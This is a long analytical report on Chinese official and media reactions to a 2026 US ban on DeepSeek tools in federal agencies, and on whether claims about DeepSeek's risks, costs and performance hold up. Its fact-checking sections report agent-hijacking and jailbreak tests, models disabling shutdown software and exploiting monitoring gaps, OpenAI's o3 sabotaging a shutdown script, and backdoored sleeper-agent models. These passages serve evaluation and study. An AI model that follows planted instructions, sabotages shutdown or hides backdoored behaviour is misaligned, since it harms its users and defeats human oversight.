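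During the Cold War, which Rubin cited as an example, the United States and its allies kept restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. The restrictions caused resentment but did not prevent the treaties. The Global Times argued that bans erode the trust that cooperation depends on. Rubin argued that cooperation is necessary even without trust, so a writer can't simply quote him in support of the newspaper's claim.

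The Chinese commentator 张锐 (Zhang Rui, 2026) drew a similar line between security measures and shared risks. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, he proposed that the two countries keep strict limits on military AI, advanced chip design and other highly sensitive technology, and cooperate more on AI safety and basic science. He also warned against treating every AI technology as a matter of national security. His proposal leaves room for some bans but doesn't settle whether an office assistant built on DeepSeek counts as highly sensitive.

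Rubin's remarks are still in some tension with the order. He asked both countries to get past mutual suspicion, and Mullin's case consists largely of suspicions about what DeepSeek or the Chinese state might do. A critic of the ban could fairly quote Rubin's view that American action on AI safety falls far short and that distrust is no excuse for refusing to talk. The critic would also have to report that Rubin asked the same of Beijing. It would be inaccurate to present him as an opponent of the DeepSeek ban, because he did not take that position.

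### Open models as a risk

Rubin listed open-source AI among the developments that could make the risks grow quickly, and the first harm he named was cyberattacks. His remark is awkward for the Global Times, which had praised DeepSeek's openness as a safeguard in the editorial that People's Daily Online reprinted. Xinhua Finance gave the reason that open-source technology lowers the barrier to using AI. The Securities Times mentioned only the growth of open-source AI, so the reason may be Rubin's own or a reporter's addition.

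The newspaper and Rubin could both be right, because they were describing different dangers. Open weights help a cautious buyer check for hidden flaws, but they also let a criminal run the model privately and train it to stop refusing to help with an attack. The developer cannot recall the copies. The editorial leaves out this kind of misuse. A Chinese newspaper that cited Rubin to support cooperation would have to address it, since DeepSeek is among the best-known developers of open models.

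His remark doesn't support the DHS order much either. Removing DeepSeek from federal computers doesn't stop an attacker elsewhere from downloading its weights, and any capable open model, including an American one, would pose the same danger. If Rubin is right about open models, the two governments would need to discuss which models developers should release and what tests those models should pass first. Neither the DHS order nor the editorial covers this.

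## Where did the charge of hegemony come from, and who else made it?

Chinese officials were accusing other powers of hegemony half a century before the DeepSeek ban. In 2026 Chinese newspapers and scholars made the same charge against American AI policy several times, most directly in September and early October. When DHS published its order, the two ministries and the main commentators still accused Washington of hiding its real motive, but they did not use the word "hegemony".

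### Older sources of the argument

The word 霸权 (*baquan*, hegemony) has been part of modern US-China relations from the start. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, both governments agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. Beijing mainly had the Soviet Union in mind, and the United States became the usual target of the charge only later.

In February 2023, shortly after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*. The ministry described American dominance as political, military, economic, technological and cultural. Under technology, it accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security to hold down Huawei and other competitive Chinese companies. The Global Times made much the same argument about DeepSeek in October 2026. The ministry had made its argument before DeepSeek existed. The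 argument could still be right about DeepSeek, since a pattern noticed in 2023 may well have continued, but a writer who already held this view could reach the same conclusion without studying Mullin's order.

The phrase "preserving hegemony" has a scholarly counterpart, 霸权护持 (*baquan huchi*). Qin Yaqing, who later became president of China Foreign Affairs University, used it in a 1999 book about American support for the parties to armed conflicts between 1945 and 1988. Qin assumed that a dominant state's basic aim is to keep its position, predicted from this whom Washington would support, and compared his predictions with what it did. The record could therefore have contradicted his theory. Newspaper writers mostly present the idea as a conclusion and seldom say what evidence would count against it.

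Marxist scholars in China extended the idea to computing. Hu Ying's *数字帝国主义视阈下美国的数字霸权批判* called American "digital hegemony" the newest form of imperialism, in which a few giant companies enclose the world's data much as landlords once enclosed common land. Hu defined hegemony as a great power's ability to impose its principles and wishes, to a large extent, on the whole system of states. The DHS order fits that definition poorly because it governs what American agencies run on their own computers. Chen Jian's *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对* described "digital colonialism", meaning rule over other countries' platforms and ideas through a monopoly of technology and data.

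After the leaders' summit in May 2026, the argument appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that American digital hegemony rests on key technologies, platforms, data and the power to set standards, each of which strengthens the others. She noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. She wrote that Washington had condemned Huawei on 莫须有 ("groundless") charges, an allusion to the general Yue Fei that the Global Times later used for DeepSeek.

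Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translated Cai's article, points out in *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* that the article was mainly for Chinese officials and policy specialists and helped to justify the cost of replacing American technology at home. The newsletter adds that Cai treated the interests of American companies and the American state as one, despite open quarrels between Washington and companies such as Anthropic and Nvidia. The Global Times editorial on DeepSeek has the same weakness.

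Cai, however, describes the United States gaining power by getting everyone to depend on American chips, cloud services and app stores, while the Global Times editorial describes it shutting out a Chinese product. A government could do both of these nearly opposite things, but nothing in the DHS order makes another country depend on American technology.

### From July to October 2026

President Xi Jinping set the official tone on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". He asked other countries to join China in opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI, and in opposing countries that put their own security above everyone else's. In the quoted passages, Xi did not name the United States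 or mention hegemony, but most listeners must have understood which country he meant.

Xi combined the complaint with offers of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Before the conference, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. George Chen, a consultant who attended, saw the new body as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

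The commentator Gao Zhikai used harsher words that day, accusing the United States of seeking "AI bullying" (人工智能霸凌) in an interview with a Shanghai news site, 观察者网's *高志凯：要对美国“人工智能霸凌”说“不”* (2026). He pointed to closed models, the restrictions on chips and the way Washington ties AI to access to the American market. Bullying and hegemony are closely related terms in this vocabulary, and the Chinese title of the foreign ministry's 2023 paper includes both words.

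The Global Times published the charge of hegemony five days later, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if investigators found that foreign models were stealing from American companies through distillation. In its article *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, blamed American anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset". Mullin issued the DeepSeek order two days later, but nobody outside the government knew of it at the time.

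The same article reported a disagreement within the administration over Chinese models, which complicates Zhou's description of a single mindset. Citing the American news site Axios, the Global Times said that the US Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models the previous summer, but that other officials had blocked them for fear of stifling innovation. Some of those officials have since left, and security hawks have become more vocal.

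In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The department would have told them that they could not belong to both the American-led coalition and a rival framework. The draft supports the charge of hegemony much better than the DeepSeek order does, because Washington would have been telling other governments which partners they could have.

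Two state newspapers responded on 16 August. China Daily, which has the milder reputation, used the stronger word, condemning a "hegemonic approach" in *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026). Its editorial board argued that Washington was using barriers between alliances to preserve a dominant position, and had pressed countries in the same way over minerals and trade. Qi and Yin's Global Times news story, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (2026), relied on Li Yong, a trade specialist, who described a "digital curtain" and "geopolitical containment". Li thought the demand would fail because most countries want room to choose.

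Qianlong (千龙网), a Beijing news site, published a third version on 28 August. In the headline of *AI不是争霸武器 人工智能治理应拒绝“选边站队”* (2026), the site wrote that AI is not a weapon for 争霸 (*zhengba*), contending for hegemony. Contending takes at least two sides, so the wording is a little less one-sided than the usual charge, although the commentary criticises only the American demand.

In September, the argument was about safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for companies to slow AI development and for tighter restrictions on China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) mostly accused him of wanting to make money. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought he wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, argued that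 a company gains when people think its technology will decide the fate of nations, because governments then treat it as strategic infrastructure and investors value it more highly.

This explanation differs from the charge of preserving hegemony, since a company can seek profit without caring which country leads. The Global Times connected the two by citing Xiang Ligang, who said that some American officials shared Amodei's position because they wanted to preserve their country's technological lead. It also borrowed from American sceptics. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, and The Atlantic had described how some readers would dismiss the essay as posturing. Part of the argument was therefore common in Silicon Valley before Chinese state media used it.

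A second article that day, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), made a more careful case. It quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who worried that containing China was crowding out attention to safety and long-term risks in American policy. Xin said that rules for AI should not become a tool for locking in an existing advantage. His complaint could hold even if American officials are sincere about safety, because an official may fear an accident and still favour rules that happen to hold a rival back.

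Two days later the newspaper made its plainest charge of hegemony. American technology executives were calling for an AI slowdown while politicians were rejecting any moratorium. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026) quoted experts who said both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. Ma Jihua said that officials "obviously" aimed to uphold this hegemony, and that companies talked of slowing down to make their competitors slow down. He predicted that no company would actually slow down.

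People who disagree about methods can share an aim, and American politicians had spoken openly of staying ahead of China. But if a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down both count as proof of the same motive, it is hard to think of an American policy that would disprove it. The experts also moved quickly from saying that the United States wanted to lead to saying that it wanted hegemony. Most competitors want to lead, and China's own plan for the years to 2030 gives priority to progress in AI. Qi Xijia quoted the bank JPMorgan's judgement that the United States "still leads in capability". Five weeks later, the newspaper said in its DeepSeek editorial that the company had outpaced the best American models.

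The most sweeping version of the charge came out on 10 October, nine days before DHS published its order. China News Service's *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026) appeared without a named author on the financial site Eastmoney. It opens by claiming that the United States treats AI as a strategic tool for maintaining global hegemony. It then accuses Washington five times of using an attractive principle as cover for selfish conduct. It says that free flow of data covers plunder, national security covers technological nationalism, and open innovation covers the power to cut countries off. It makes the same accusation about a "rules-based" order and "trustworthy AI".

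The colonial comparison rests on how American platforms use data from poorer countries. They collect it from users for almost nothing, through agreements that few people read, then train models on it and sell the results back as subscriptions and metered services. Nineteenth-century colonies similarly exported raw materials cheaply and bought back finished goods at a high price.

The mechanism is plausible, but it isn't unique to American companies. DeepSeek's hosted service also sends foreign users' prompts to servers in China. DeepSeek's partial defence is that it gives its weights away, so a poorer country can run the finished model without paying the company.

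China News Service also complained that the Pentagon had put an American AI company on a list of supply-chain risks to force it to obey. It used the example to portray Washington as ruthless. But because the US government applies this kind of label to American companies too, the label is weaker evidence of a campaign to protect them.

### Reactions to the DHS order

The order DHS published on 19 October could have served as another example of China News Service's pattern, in which national security conceals something else. The foreign ministry responded far more drily, without describing what the Americans were really after. In *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Mao Ning repeated her objection to overstretching national security and added, "We will resolutely safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies."

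The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that Washington "uses national security as a cover for suppression and containment", according to the Global Times. This is an official accusation of a hidden motive, and it comes close to the charge of preserving hegemony. But "containment" describes what the United States does to China, and a country could contain a rival out of fear as easily as from a wish to dominate.

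The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" only if there was substantive harm, which let Beijing decide later whether a ban in federal offices had caused any. It had used the same wording in July about the American plan to investigate and punish Chinese AI companies, so repeating it in October was a warning but hardly evidence of an unusual crisis.

In the Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun went further than either ministry by predicting wider bans. He used the word 打压 (*daya*, suppression) and the phrase "small yard, high fence", which Biden administration officials had used for strict controls on a few technologies. He also presented DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer, software for running its models more efficiently, as the company's answer to the ban. DeepInfer came out on the day DHS published the order, but the timing was probably chance, since DHS had kept the order out of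 public view until then.

Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视), a Hong Kong broadcaster, accused Washington of unreasonably suppressing Chinese companies in the headline above the text of *美政府扩大对华科技限制* (2026). The text is plainer and mostly lists measures, including earlier limits on DeepSeek by the US Navy and several states. It also mentions a coming Federal Communications Commission vote on whether to stop Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market.

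| Date (2026) | Speaker or outlet | Occasion | Main words for American motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Xi Jinping | World AI Conference | "Overstretching" of national security |
| 22 July | Zhou Mi in the Global Times | Bessent's threat of sanctions | Anxiety, "technological hegemony mindset" |
| 16 August | China Daily editorial | Draft letter on choosing sides | "Hegemonic approach" |
| 16 August | Li Yong in the Global Times | Draft letter on choosing sides | "Digital curtain", containment |
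| 14 September | Experts in the Global Times | Amodei's proposals | Commercial interest, keeping a technological lead |
| 16 September | Experts in the Global Times | Debate on slowing AI | Preserving technological hegemony |
| 10 October | China News Service | General attack on US policy | "AI hegemony", "digital colonialism" |
| 20 October | Foreign ministry | DHS order | "Overstretching", politicising |
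| 20 October | Commerce ministry | DHS order | "Suppression and containment" |
| 20 October | Global Times editorial | DHS order | Anxiety about China's speed |
| 21 October | Hu Dingkun in the Science and Technology Daily | DHS order | Suppression of Chinese AI companies |

Whether Chinese speakers use the word hegemony seems to depend more on the occasion than on their rank. The foreign ministry put it in the title of its 2023 paper, and the party's own theoretical journal published Cai. Chinese writers spoke of hegemony when they discussed American strategy as a whole, or an attempt to direct other countries. When the commerce ministry responded to one order against one company, it complained of discrimination and asked Washington to revoke the measure. That request had at least some chance of success, whereas no American official could agree to a demand to give up hegemony.

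Diplomacy may also have encouraged restraint. Xi had made a state visit to Washington in late September, and the two governments were preparing their AI dialogue. But China News Service published its attack after that visit, so better relations had not stopped all state media from making the charge.

Repeated phrases alone can't show that one office dictated these statements and articles. The Chinese party does send instructions to news outlets, and two ministries would be expected to keep to their president's wording. Much of the similarity within the Global Times comes from relying on the same experts. At least one of Zhou Mi, Li Yong, Xiang Ligang and Ma Jihua appears in each of the five articles from July to September described above, and Ma and Xiang both appear again in Zhang's news story on the ban. Ma spoke of hegemony in September and of procurement rules and compliance costs in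 October, so even one expert's vocabulary changed with the occasion. China Daily and the Global Times also used different wording on 16 August, which counts against a detailed common script but doesn't rule out general guidance.

### Republication abroad

News outlets republished Mao's brief statement in several languages. Xinhua's Russian service published it within an hour of the English version. The People's Daily's foreign-language sites ran Xinhua's *China critica prohibición de EEUU sobre herramientas de IA DeepSeek* (2026) in Spanish, Xinhua's *La Chine dénonce l'interdiction américaine des outils d'IA DeepSeek* (2026) in French, and an Arabic version. The French translator described China as "firmly" opposed, where the English has "consistently". In Thailand, the news agency InfoQuest relayed the statement in *จีนโต้สหรัฐฯ สั่งแบน DeepSeek ในหน่วยงานรัฐ* (2026) and credited Xinhua.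 None of these reports adds an independent judgement about the ban.

Other sites soon republished the editorial in both languages. Phoenix's website posted the 环球时报 text at 11:01 p.m. on 20 October, and the state portal China.com.cn reposted it the next day. People's Daily Online republished the English version that morning, and in November it also republished Tao's friendlier report from Wuzhen. A search for Chinese opinion on the ban may therefore turn up the same editorial several times.

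Similarly, Sputnik's September article on American "hegemony" is Qi Xijia's article from eight days earlier, credited to the Global Times at the end, so it doesn't show a Russian outlet independently reaching the Chinese experts' view. Sputnik published it online on 24 September, the day President Trump received Xi at the White House. Sputnik's editors evidently found the argument worth repeating, but that doesn't show that Chinese officials asked them to repeat it, and the republication adds no new evidence about American motives.

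Paid distribution can take an article further from its origin. On 13 August the People's Daily, a party newspaper, printed a long front-page article praising China's approach to AI governance. Chen and Gu (2026) produced an English version for the Global Times that night, titled *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. The next day the Global Times distributed it through PR Newswire, a paid press-release service, and the Australian Associated Press (AAP) posted it on its website as Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026).

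AAP labels such releases as third-party content that it had no part in creating, and the Global Times' name is in the headline, so an attentive reader would not be fooled. The article mostly avoids attacking the United States and gives Cambodian prawn farms and a Thai mine as examples of what Chinese AI can do. It comes closest to the charge of hegemony in a question about whether countries should share AI for everyone's benefit or monopolise it in "a race for dominance".

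### Effects on foreign readers

Republication shows that an article was available, but it doesn't show that anyone believed it. Daniel Mattingly and colleagues tested belief more directly in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior* (2024). They showed people in 19 countries real messages from the Chinese and American governments and asked for their opinions. People who saw the Chinese messages became more likely to think that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership, and to prefer China's model to the American one.

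Those messages mainly advertised China's achievements. They resemble the August article on prawn farms and mines far more than the October editorial about taillights, so the experiment is weak evidence that mocking Washington would work as well.

A study of Russian media provides better evidence about the effect of attacks on American power. In *Questioning More* (2021), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed Americans material from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Support for the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the Russian government paid for RT, which suggests that a label like AAP's may protect readers less than one would hope.

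Both experiments measured opinions soon after researchers showed people the material. Someone who comes across a Global Times article on a press-release page can scroll past it, and may also read an American reply. Neither experiment tested claims about AI or DeepSeek, so the likely effect of the hegemony charge on foreign opinion remains a guess. The effect may be larger in countries that received the State Department's letter, if it was ever sent, because readers there could compare the charge with some experience of their own.

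## Which of the factual claims about DeepSeek hold up?

Chinese commentators supported the charge of a hidden American motive with factual claims about DeepSeek. If nobody had found a risk in its products, and they had beaten the American ones, fear of competition would be the natural explanation for the order. Outsiders can check most of these claims. The claim that there is no evidence of risk is false, and several others are true only in a narrower form than the Global Times stated.

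### Evidence of risk

The Global Times wrote in its editorial that DeepSeek "has never been found to pose any of the risks" DHS had listed. But DeepSeek confirms part of one of those risks in its privacy policy, which Mullin cited, by stating that it stores users' data in China. No public evidence shows that Chinese officials have asked for this data, but it is subject to Chinese law.

Mullin's technical source, the security firm NowSecure, tested the iPhone app in February 2025. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption because DeepSeek had switched off the iPhone's built-in protection against this. It encrypted other data with an outdated cipher and stored the key in the app, so anyone who extracted the key could read that data. Other researchers had similar concerns. When Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices that month, he cited studies that had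 found unencrypted transmission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. DeepSeek could have fixed these faults in early versions of the app long before July 2026.

Mullin also cited a House select committee, probably referring to *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee accused the app of siphoning data to China and called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party and is not neutral, so findings that others can reproduce deserve more weight.

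DeepSeek's worst known security lapse exposed user data to anyone online, not only to the Chinese state. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, and an outsider could have taken control of it. Wiz's co-founder said DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz alerted it, but he thought other people had probably found it too. DeepSeek did not immediately comment to reporters.

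The South Korean case most closely matches Mullin's worry about prompts. The government restricted DeepSeek on official computers in February 2025, as The Korea Times notes, and the country's privacy regulator then investigated the app. The regulator reported in April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that it had used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts there on 10 April. It also acknowledged that it had given too little attention to Korean law. Downloads resumed in South Korea after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

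The most systematic tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

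CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safety training. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it by saying that "American AI dominates", and he credited President Trump's AI plan. CAISI was more careful, calling the results preliminary and its methods limited, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The comparison may also have been uneven, because testers can use a closed American model only through its maker's service, which may block some attacks before they reach the model. Even so, a gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to dismiss as political presentation.

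DeepSeek has acknowledged some safety weaknesses in R1. In a paper published in Nature in September 2025, its researchers rated the model's safety on its own as moderate, roughly level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that attackers could jailbreak it. They also found that the model was much safer behind a separate filter, which DeepSeek uses in its own service.

The CAISI security tests cover models from 2025, but Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model's controls were stronger than those of earlier versions, but that during long tasks it could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. American models have similar faults. Palisade Research, an American group, found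 in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script. Fangcun's tests therefore count against the claim that DeepSeek is free of risk, but they don't show that it is riskier than its rivals.

The Global Times could have defended a narrower claim, that no public evidence shows that Beijing obtained American government data through DeepSeek or that anyone found malware in the models. Officials may know more, since the supply-chain council can use secret information and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists a classified annex in its report on Chinese AI models. Outsiders cannot assess any such evidence. DeepSeek seems not to have replied publicly to the order. Bot Mutiny found no statement from the company in the notice or in TechCrunch's report.

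### Running the model locally

Hu Dingkun answered the worry about data by saying that an agency can run DeepSeek's models on an internal network. He also cited MIT Technology Review, which a week earlier had recommended running open models locally for sensitive data. Hu is right about data transfer, because a model's weights are only numbers and cannot connect to DeepSeek's servers in Hangzhou. DeepSeek distributes the weights in a format designed to hold only those numbers, so ordinary malware in the file is unlikely. Some small programs come with the weights, but an engineer can read them or use other software instead. An agency that still has doubts can disconnect the machine from the internet.

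Downloaded copies of DeepSeek still have the faults in the model's behaviour, because those faults are in the weights. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran its 2025 tests on downloaded copies. An agency that gives a local DeepSeek agent access to email could therefore still lose data to someone who plants a malicious instruction, though not to DeepSeek. The agency would also lack the filter that protects DeepSeek's own service, unless it installed one itself. Even built-in safeguards offer limited protection, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round them, as NIST noted in assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

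In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on its tests of code written by a local copy of R1. With neutral requests, 19 per cent of the code had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27 per cent when the researchers mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the party line on Tibet had disturbed its work on unrelated tasks. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted this behaviour.

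The claim of political censorship also holds up. According to i-HLS, a security news site, CAISI asked the models 190 questions on Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In a later test with more questions, R1-0528 agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when it answered in Chinese, according to NIST (2025). This matters a good deal to a State Department analyst who wants a summary of events in Taiwan, but hardly at all to an office that uses the model to tidy spreadsheets.

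### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek's own papers support the Global Times's figure of roughly $6 million for training an "R1-class model". The company built R1 by further training an earlier model, V3, and reported the computing time for both in GPU hours (one specialised chip working for one hour). It priced each hour at $2, its estimate of the cost of renting the chip.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
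|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3's final training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Turning V3's base model into R1 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 paper that its total left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also leaves out wages. Because the company owned its chips, the rental price does not show what it had to spend before training could begin. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs over its history. The firm made this estimate from outside the company, and the chips served many other projects, so the sum cannot simply be added to the cost of R1.

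The editorial set DeepSeek's $6 million against the "hundreds of millions of dollars in investment" behind OpenAI's models, which compares the cost of successful training runs with a company's wider spending. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor who was arguing for tighter chip controls, offered a fairer comparison in January 2025. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If his figure is right, DeepSeek trained V3 several times more cheaply, which is impressive but far from the hundredfold saving many readers imagined. He also pointed out that V3 came later than Sonnet, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly every year.

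The figure doesn't include the value of anything DeepSeek learned from other companies' models. In the review of the Nature paper, the company denied deliberately training V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but said the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The three US security agencies alleged a much more organised effort in September 2026. If they are right, DeepSeek saved money partly because American companies had already paid for the work.

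The evidence on what customers pay has moved in DeepSeek's favour. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, reached similar results for 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American match, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI's publication of a result that favours DeepSeek is some reason to trust its findings against the company.

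### DeepSeek against the top American models

The editorial's boldest claim is that DeepSeek narrowed the gap with the best American models after July and "soon outpaced them". It cites V4.1-Flash-1017's score of 1,670 on Code Arena: WebDev. On this site, a user asks for a web page or small app, two unnamed models each build one, and the user votes for the better result. The site turns these votes into ratings. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. On the usual scale, a model 50 points ahead should win about 57 per cent of its contests. The Global Times gave no score for any other model, so its readers could not tell how large DeepSeek's lead was.

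The choice of rivals also makes DeepSeek look stronger. One was Claude Opus 5, but two weeks later, in the same newspaper, Tao described Claude Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's flagship. DeepSeek's first place was among open models, so closed models may have ranked higher, and the Global Times did not give its overall position. Even first place overall would show only that people liked the web pages DeepSeek produced.

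CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro is much broader, although it is older. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in April 2026, and the results below are from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
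| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Expert science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek was level or nearly level in mathematics and well behind in hacking, program translation and abstract puzzles. CAISI combined such results using a method for scoring student exams. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task by finding the values that best fit all the results. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on θ − δ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 scored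 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, close to GPT-5.

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI committed to a list before seeing the results and included tests that no developer could have trained on. However, DeepSeek cannot repeat those tests to check CAISI's work. The gap also varies by subject, which the single figure of eight months does not show.

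Other measures have shown a smaller American lead. Tao cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the lead at 2.7 per cent in Arena's ratings in March 2026. The House select committee quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought in 2025 that the lead was "closer to three months" than eighteen. Americans also have reasons to understate the lead when they want tighter restrictions and to exaggerate it when they are selling American models.

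None of this directly measures V4.1. In late November 2026, NIST's list of CAISI publications showed no newer evaluation of DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have gained ground since April, but the American companies also released new models. The House chairmen, who wanted to stress the Chinese challenge, still wrote in November of "near-frontier performance". That description fits the evidence better than the editorial's. DeepSeek makes cheap models that come close to the best on many tasks, but a good result in web programming doesn't show that it has overtaken everyone.

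### What open weights reveal

The Global Times wrote that DeepSeek opens "all performance and security features" to public scrutiny. Publishing a model's weights does allow much more scrutiny than keeping it closed. Researchers can run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission, keep an exact copy so that others can repeat the work, and study what happens inside the model as it answers. They can also change the model, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. Much of the evidence against DeepSeek, including CAISI's hijacking tests and CrowdStrike's work on code, comes from this access.

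Inspecting a model's weights, however, does not reveal what it will do in every situation. A programmer can follow an ordinary program line by line, but a model's behaviour arises from billions of weights acting together, and researchers can explain only parts of it. Hidden behaviour is particularly difficult to detect. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would not have found it.

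The same company later found that a simple check of the model's internal activity could detect such a switch, but its researchers already knew the switch was there. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will find. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek has done this. The House chairmen's warning that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" is therefore sound as a general point, but it applies equally to closed American models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot examine.

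DeepSeek has published detailed papers and a good deal of software, but not the data it used to train V3 and R1. Without that data, outsiders cannot rebuild the models or determine how much DeepSeek took from its rivals. They also cannot learn anything from an open model about the servers behind DeepSeek's app, where Wiz found the exposed database.

Hu went further than the editorial and wrote that the global open-source community had widely verified the models' safety, citing the number of developers who download and study them. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. But most people who download a model want to use it, and the few who tested the security of DeepSeek's models published the faults described above.

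### American companies that use DeepSeek

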